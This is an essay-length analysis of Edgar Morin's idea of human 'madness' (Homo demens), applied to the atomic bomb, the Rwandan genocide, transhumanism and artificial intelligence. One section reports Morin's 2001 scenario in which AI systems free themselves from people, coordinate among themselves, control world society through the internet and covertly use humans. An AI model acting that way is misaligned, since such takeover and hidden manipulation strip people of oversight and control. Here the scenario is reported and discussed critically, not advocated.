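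The Manhattan Project employed some 130,000 people, by Just International's figure, and most had no idea what they were making. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, kept them ignorant for secrecy, so this division of knowledge was not a result of academic specialisation. Some of the specialists saw the whole clearly. In June 1945 a group in Chicago under James Franck warned the government that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. Oppenheimer later wrote, in a passage quoted in Time's *Expiation*, that the decisive physics "came straight out of our laboratories and our journals". He was making the connection that Morin accused scientists of avoiding. Morin's claim that scientists have little power over what they produce is better supported, since the government went ahead despite the Chicago group's warning.

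Morin used Einstein as an example of the ecology of action. He wrote that Einstein, as a pacifist, had felt responsible to humanity when he opposed all military preparations, and felt even more responsible when he pressed for the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard and other physicists feared a German bomb, and in August 1939 Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had largely drafted. Germany surrendered before the bomb was ready, and the United States dropped it on Japan. Einstein later said he wouldn't have signed if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

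Morin simplified the story. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt warned that atomic bombs might be possible and asked for faster research and a secure supply of uranium, but it didn't ask him to build a bomb. The committee that Roosevelt set up in response did little at first, and a British report of 1941 probably did more to get the work started. In a chapter added in 1990, Morin even says that Einstein asked for the thermonuclear bomb, a different and later weapon. The example still holds despite these errors, because Einstein acted out of fear of Germany and the United States used the bomb against Japan.

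### Too much reason or too little

The builders of the bomb may have reasoned too much, or too little about what they were doing. Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno took the first view in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1944), which called reason totalitarian. Dagorn (2005), in *Contre l’intelligence aveugle*, points out that Morin drew the opposite conclusion from very similar complaints, because he thought people could become aware of their blindness and correct it. The playwright Jean-Paul Chartier recalls Morin saying at a conference in 2000 that reason could become a mad passion. Chartier replied that it is always mad. But people use reason every day to find mistakes in their reasoning, which they couldn't do if Chartier were right.

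Morin answered that the amount of reason matters less than whether it stays open to correction. In an article first published in French in 1987, the sociologist Gabriel Gosselin mostly agrees but thinks "closed" is the wrong word. He prefers to say that people have made reason sacred.

Morin wrote of the cult of the goddess Reason during the French Revolution, and of reason as an idol that brings truth and salvation. Gosselin takes this literally. He argues that rationalists believed they had got rid of the sacred but had only moved it. His example is Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics and whose doctrine became state policy. On this view, opening reason to new facts is not enough, because people don't require what they hold sacred to be justified. Somebody also has to ask what power science has and whom that power serves.

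Gosselin's account describes the bomb better than Morin's own term does. The physicists at Los Alamos constantly corrected their calculations, so their reasoning was open in the ordinary sense, but almost nobody questioned whether the work should go on. Scientists can be completely honest about evidence and still treat their laboratory's existence as beyond discussion. Gosselin's remedy is less convincing. He worries that people who stop worshipping science will just worship something else, so he wants to "consecrate" reason by restoring its ties with everything that isn't science. It's hard to see how anyone would know when those ties had been restored.

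### A trait that everyone shares

The most serious difficulty with blaming human madness is that all human beings share it. If *Homo sapiens* has been *demens* from the start, madness can't explain why the first atomic bomb appeared in 1945, or why only nine states have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built six and then dismantled them, and Sweden gave up its programme, although people in both countries have the same kind of brain as everyone else.

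The American social theorist Murray Bookchin, in *Re-enchanting Humanity* (1995), attacks writers who attribute technology's damage to our "innate hubris". He thinks they teach people to distrust reason, when the forces that deserve to be called demonic are giant corporations and nation-states. In his prologue he mainly targets deep ecologists, sociobiologists, New Age mystics and postmodernists, and doesn't name Morin. But the criticism applies to Morin's sentence about the madness that drives us to mastery, because there Morin holds "us" responsible for what particular people decided.

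It applies much less to the rest of his work. Like Bookchin, Morin wanted more reason of a better kind, and he also named institutions as causes. In 1982 he included capital and the state in the circuit that drives science. *Au-delà des Lumières* describes science, technology, economics and profit as an engine that propels the planet without a pilot. In 2024 Morin called uncontrolled profit a major cause of the ecological crisis, and also blamed technocracy and the rivalry between the United States, Russia and China.

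Morin also gave a historical explanation for the West's head start. Following the historian Joseph Needham, he wrote that China had invented gunpowder and the compass without much upheaval because its society was stable. In Europe, where kings were fighting their own nobles, cannon brought down the castles and caused great upheaval. Science and technology then grew together, "sans doute, de façon démente" (no doubt in a demented way). His picture of a stable China is out of date, since Chinese armies fought one another with gunpowder weapons for centuries. But it is the right kind of explanation, because it relies on a difference between China and Europe.

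Morin's definition of rationalisation includes blaming all of humanity's ills on a single cause. He mocked people who explained the Nazi extermination camps by German industry's wish for cheap soap. By the same definition, explaining the bomb by hubris alone, or by corporations alone, is also a rationalisation. The weakness of his reply is that he lists many causes but hardly ever says how much each one contributed.

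Morin didn't always follow his own rule. In *Dialogue sur notre nature humaine* (Cyrulnik and Morin, 2010), a conversation with the psychiatrist Boris Cyrulnik, he says that the human brain tends to become demented and gives Rwanda as an example. He says that two peoples who had lived together peacefully turned to "mutual violence" when a murderous delirium broke out in one and then in the other. The website France Génocide Tutsi, which reproduces the passage, accuses him of repeating deniers' claims that the 1994 genocide was spontaneous and that there were two genocides.

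The accusation is a fair reading of Morin's words, whatever he intended. Hutu officials, army officers and militia leaders organised the killing of at least half a million Tutsi in about a hundred days. They used lists, roadblocks and a radio station, and Jean Kambanda, the head of the government at the time, later pleaded guilty to genocide and conspiracy to commit it. Historians disagree about how early the planning began, but hardly any think the killing was spontaneous. The mainly Tutsi rebel army also killed civilians, in much smaller numbers, and few historians call that a second genocide. Many of the killers used machetes, so the case also shows that genocide needs little advanced technology.

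Morin gave a better account in 1982, when he wrote that the people who hold power make decisions, so power is not an anonymous force, and a history that leaves those people out is mutilated. On that view, an explanation of the Rwandan genocide begins with its organisers and asks about delirium only in the people who obeyed them. "Delirium" may be the wrong word even for those people. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed about two hundred convicted killers in Rwandan prisons, and they spoke mostly of fear of the advancing rebels and pressure from other Hutu men.

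## What Morin said about transhumanism and artificial intelligence

Morin closed his 2015 essay on the two humanisms with two ways in which humanity might be transformed. One was a world society whose members treat the Earth as a common home, which he thought improbable for the time being. The other was transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and, in some versions, death. He considered this one very likely, although he said that nobody had heard of it twenty years earlier. (In fact the biologist Julian Huxley used the word in 1957, and Californian enthusiasts had organised around the idea by the early 1990s.)

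### Longer lives and conscious machines

Morin briefly describes the transhumanist programme. Stem cells would let people live longer without ageing, people would unite ever more closely with their technology, especially computers, and machines would acquire more and more human characteristics, perhaps even consciousness. He writes that the movement turns itself into a myth only when transhumanists predict immortality, and he doesn't treat the rest as fantasy.

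He did not want to ban the techniques either. Near the end of the essay he calls scientific possibilities in general "utterly marvellous and terrifying". He thought that changes to human biology and technology would do good only if people also made intellectual, ethical, political and social progress. Without that progress, the changes would make already serious problems much worse.

He gives two examples. The first is that only the rich and powerful would get the longer lives. This worry is well founded, since Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2016 that the richest one per cent of American men could already expect to live nearly fifteen years longer than the poorest one per cent. The neuroscientists Danièle Tritsch and Jean Mariani share the worry in CNRS Le Journal's *Transhumanisme* (2018), though they point out that such technologies can quickly get cheaper, as DNA sequencing did.

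Morin's other example is the problem of granting human rights to thinking robots once they become conscious. He gives it one sentence and doesn't say which rights he means or how anyone would recognise a conscious robot.

### Immortality and the denial of death

Morin once came close to the transhumanist hope himself, as Morin and Mazzeo (2014) discuss in *Mai perdere la curiosità!* ("Never Lose Your Curiosity!"), a conversation for a new Italian edition of *L'Homme et la mort*. When he wrote that book, Morin believed that biology could give people "amortality", a life with no fixed end that an accident could still cut short. He relied on experiments in which embryonic cells seemed to live indefinitely as long as they were fed. In 1961 Leonard Hayflick and Paul Moorhead showed that normal human cells divide only about fifty times.

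Morin changed his mind at the Salk Institute, where the chemist Leslie Orgel told him that errors inevitably build up as cells turn genetic information into proteins, until the organism dies. He concluded that he had believed a myth. Much later, the biologist Jean-Claude Ameisen assured him that the first edition had been right, and the discovery of stem cells in adults renewed his interest. By 2014 he thought that people might one day replace worn-out organs the way they change a car's spark plugs, and said it would be nice to live to 120.

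He still rejected immortality, for several reasons. The sun and the universe will die. Bacteria and viruses keep adapting to whatever people use against them. A plane crash would still kill someone who never aged, and Morin thought such a person would fear death more because it would no longer be everyone's fate. If people lived for five or six hundred years, they would have to stop having children, and a society without new generations would lose its main source of new ideas.

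The argument about children is the best of these, though it depends on how many people want them, and birth rates have fallen below replacement level in much of the world. The argument about fear is weaker, because a twenty-year-old has far more years to lose in a plane crash than a ninety-year-old but doesn't seem more afraid of flying.

The promise of immortality looks like a modern case of the denial of death that Morin described in 1973, but he doesn't make this connection in the 2015 essay. In 2014 he linked transhumanism to the hopes for biology in his 1951 book, not to the book's account of graves and myths. He comes closest in Truong's *Cette crise nous pousse à nous interroger sur notre mode de vie*, an interview that Le Monde published in April 2020, during the first Covid lockdown. There he speaks of the "euphoric madness" of transhumanism, which carries the myth of mastery to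 its extreme by predicting that man will become immortal and control everything through artificial intelligence. He doesn't mention burial or the brain, so the reader again has to connect this madness with *Homo demens*.

The connection works for some transhumanists but not for others. The mourner Morin described in 1973 knows that a man is dead and lays out food for him anyway. Cryonics is quite close to this, since a company freezes a customer's body after death in the hope that future doctors will revive it. But a biologist who tries to slow ageing in mice accepts that animals die and wants them to live longer, and everyone can see if her experiment fails.

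### Hubris or bad science

Morin's idea of hubris widened after 1973 to include large projects as well as rage and desire. In a lecture from the academic year 2012–2013, *Derrière l'humanisme, l'humain* ("Behind Humanism, the Human"), he gave the pyramids and the conquests of Alexander as examples of hubris. This broader definition makes it much easier to accuse transhumanists of hubris.

Transhumanists have a good answer to Morin's account of denial in *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), a story by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. A dragon eats thousands of people every day. Nobody can kill it, so people build railways to deliver the victims, and wise men explain that being eaten gives life its meaning. When engineers work out how to kill the dragon, many people object. The dragon stands for ageing, and Bostrom argues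 that critics of transhumanism who call death natural are the ones consoling themselves with a myth.

Bostrom is right that people often praise what they can't avoid. But his fable leaves out what happens after the dragon is dead, which is what Morin's objections about inequality and births address. The fable also doesn't settle how much Morin and the transhumanists disagree. Anyone who hopes that people will live to 120 with replacement organs already accepts much of the transhumanists' practical programme.

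Another reply is that humanity must be daring to survive. In *Humanism and its discontents* (2022), the anthropologist Paul Jorion calls transhumanism "The Enlightenment recovered" and describes it as a justification for whatever daring steps the survival of the species requires, on Earth or elsewhere. Morin agreed that survival requires a transformation, and in 2015 he quoted the philosopher Karl Jaspers making the same point. But he wanted people to change their consciousness and their societies before they changed their bodies. Jorion's argument could justify almost anything, since anyone who wants to take a daring step can say that survival depends on it.

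Some transhumanists do recognize the dangers, though. In 2002 Bostrom published one of the first systematic lists of ways humanity could destroy itself, and the list included a badly programmed superintelligence.

Tritsch and Mariani argue instead that the promises are false. In their view, research on ageing has made real progress, but nowhere near enough for people to live three hundred years. They call copying a mind onto a chip a fantasy, because biologists can't explain how a brain comes to be one particular person's. They also describe an "economy of promises", in which talk of eternal youth attracts large investments.

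This is hard to reconcile with the charge of hubris. If nobody can become immortal, there is no ruling class of immortals to fear, and the main harm is wasted money and false hope. Morin avoided the contradiction because he thought immortality impossible but most of the rest of the programme probable. Tritsch and Mariani still look right about minds and chips. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, whereas a human brain has some 86 billion. Their prediction about AI itself, that it would surpass people only at certain tasks, has held up less well.

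### Artificial intelligence by name

Morin's most substantial discussion of AI is in *L'Identité humaine* ("Human Identity", 2001), the fifth volume of *La Méthode*. He wrote that machines began as tools that depended completely on people and have grown more autonomous, whereas living things had some autonomy from the start. He expected software that learns from experience and "neuronal" computers that would far exceed the brain in calculating power. He thought that such machines would remain radically different from human minds unless they could feel.

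He then sketched two futures. In the good one, machines take over dull and exhausting work, and people can debate with computers as partners. In the bad one, AI systems free themselves from their human enslavers and enslave them in turn. The systems cooperate, divide up tasks and act in the interest of their own community, and they control world society through the internet. Morin mentioned the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had imagined that such machines might replace humanity. Less drastically, Morin added, dominant AI systems might still need some human qualities and use us without our suspecting it.

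This is a fairly complete outline of what people now call loss of control. But Morin presented it as one hypothesis among several and didn't say how likely it was, how it might begin or how to prevent it. He also didn't derive it from *Homo demens*. His later remarks on technology usually mention AI only briefly. He referred to intelligent and perhaps conscious robots in 2014 and 2015, and in 2020 he mocked the hope of controlling everything through AI, but he was criticizing the people who hold that hope, not warning about the machines.

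He warned more often that governments would use computers to control people. In an interview with Ginori (2023) for La Repubblica, he said that democracy was in retreat and that information technology and AI made a society of control and submission possible. In the same interview he said that *Homo sapiens* is also *Homo demens*, but he was talking about riots in France and the war in Ukraine. In *Polycrises and the quest for a 'new way'*, a 2024 interview in Politique Internationale, he warned of a "neo-totalitarianism" that would rely on smartphones, e-mail and facial recognition as well as the police. He didn't name AI there, though facial recognition depends on it.

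In 2001 Morin had imagined people losing power to machines. In these interviews he feared instead that a few people would use machines to gain power over everyone else. A state could do this without very advanced AI, and with machines that worked exactly as intended. He had feared something similar from biology, telling Mazzeo that a totalitarian state in control of genetics might breed people who were happy to be slaves. Having fought the Nazi occupation and left the Communist Party, he perhaps found this kind of domination more natural to fear than rule by machines.

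Other writers have applied Morin's ideas to today's AI more directly. In *¿Miseria cognitiva o avance tecnológico?*, an article for the broadcaster teleSUR, Dueñas (2026) treats AI as a case of what Morin called "blind intelligence", knowledge that is precise in its calculations but misses the whole. He argues that people who depend on language models accumulate a "cognitive debt" and become worse at judging for themselves. These claims about AI are Dueñas's; Morin used "blind intelligence" to describe the way people divide up knowledge.

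The comparison is only partly convincing. Morin complained about specialists who can't talk to one another, but a single language model can answer questions about law, chemistry and poetry, and may help a specialist see beyond one field. The worry about dependence is more serious, though the evidence is still thin. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT popularized the phrase "cognitive debt" with a 2025 study in which they recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions than those who wrote unaided, and often couldn't quote from their own essays. The study was small and provides little evidence about long-term effects.

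By December 2026, the machines in Morin's 2015 forecast have advanced much faster than the biology. Language models write software and prove new theorems, and Dueñas takes for granted that people consult them constantly, so the closer union with computers has largely arrived, for most people without an implant. Longer life has not arrived, and the oldest person whose age researchers have verified is still Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. Nobody has shown that any machine is conscious, but people are already arguing over whether machines should have rights. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, and in 2025 the AI company Anthropic began a research programme on whether its models have a welfare that matters.

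### Regulating delirium

Morin's remedy was what he called a regenerated humanism, which adds to Montaigne's humanism the idea that globalisation has given everyone a shared fate. People would keep the solidarity and responsibility they already feel towards family and country, and extend them to the whole planet.

He also wanted schools to teach people how they make mistakes. In CNRS Le Journal's *Edgar Morin ou l'éloge de la pensée complexe* (2018), he recalls the themes he proposed to Unesco for this purpose, including error and illusion, understanding other people, and what it is to be human. He adds that every decision is a wager, so whoever makes it should keep watching the results and change course as new information comes in.

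None of this would abolish *demens*, and Morin didn't want it to. In the lecture of 2012–2013 he said that people can't get rid of their need for myths but can enter into a dialogue with them. He said his own myth was fraternity, which he held on to knowing that it might fail. He asked people to keep a pilot light of reason burning in even the greatest passion. By this standard, a transhumanist may hope for a very long life as long as she admits that she may not get it and listens to evidence against it. Morin didn't give that example, but it fits what he told Mazzeo.

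Something similar happens with optical illusions. Two lines of equal length look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards, and they still look unequal after you measure them. But someone who knows about the illusion will measure a plank before cutting it. Education of this kind can make people more careful without changing how things seem to them.

The remedy's weakness is that it gives no guidance on particular technologies. A minister deciding whether the police may use facial recognition learns from Morin to be humble, feel solidarity and expect surprises, but not whether to allow it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is much more definite. It bans the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and allows the police to identify people in real time in public places only in narrow circumstances.

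Some of Morin's political proposals were quite specific. Morin (2024), writing in La Repubblica, called for clean energy, small farms, less bureaucracy, resistance to products designed to wear out, and "houses of solidarity" in towns and neighbourhoods. In Libération's *L'heure d'une nouvelle résistance est venue* (2024), he said that all politics should start from knowing that humans are both *sapiens* and *demens*, and referred readers to his book *La Voie* ("The Way", 2011) for the new path that could save them from authoritarian rule. Neither text contains a rule for AI. He came nearest to naming an institution in 2014, when he told Mazzeo that medical ethics committees were fairly useful because they bring together people with different beliefs to discuss cases in which two duties conflict. He thought prolonging life raised the same kind of conflict. France set up a similar pilot committee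 for digital ethics in 2019, though such committees can only advise.

Morin answered the complaint about institutions in *La Tête bien faite* ("The Well-Made Head", 1999), where he wrote that nobody can reform institutions without first reforming minds, or reform minds without first reforming institutions. He expected a minority to break this circle, as small groups had started religions and sciences. But governments have sometimes made good rules without first reforming minds. In 1987 they agreed in Montreal to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which is now slowly recovering. Specialists supplied the evidence, and the diplomats mostly pursued national interests.
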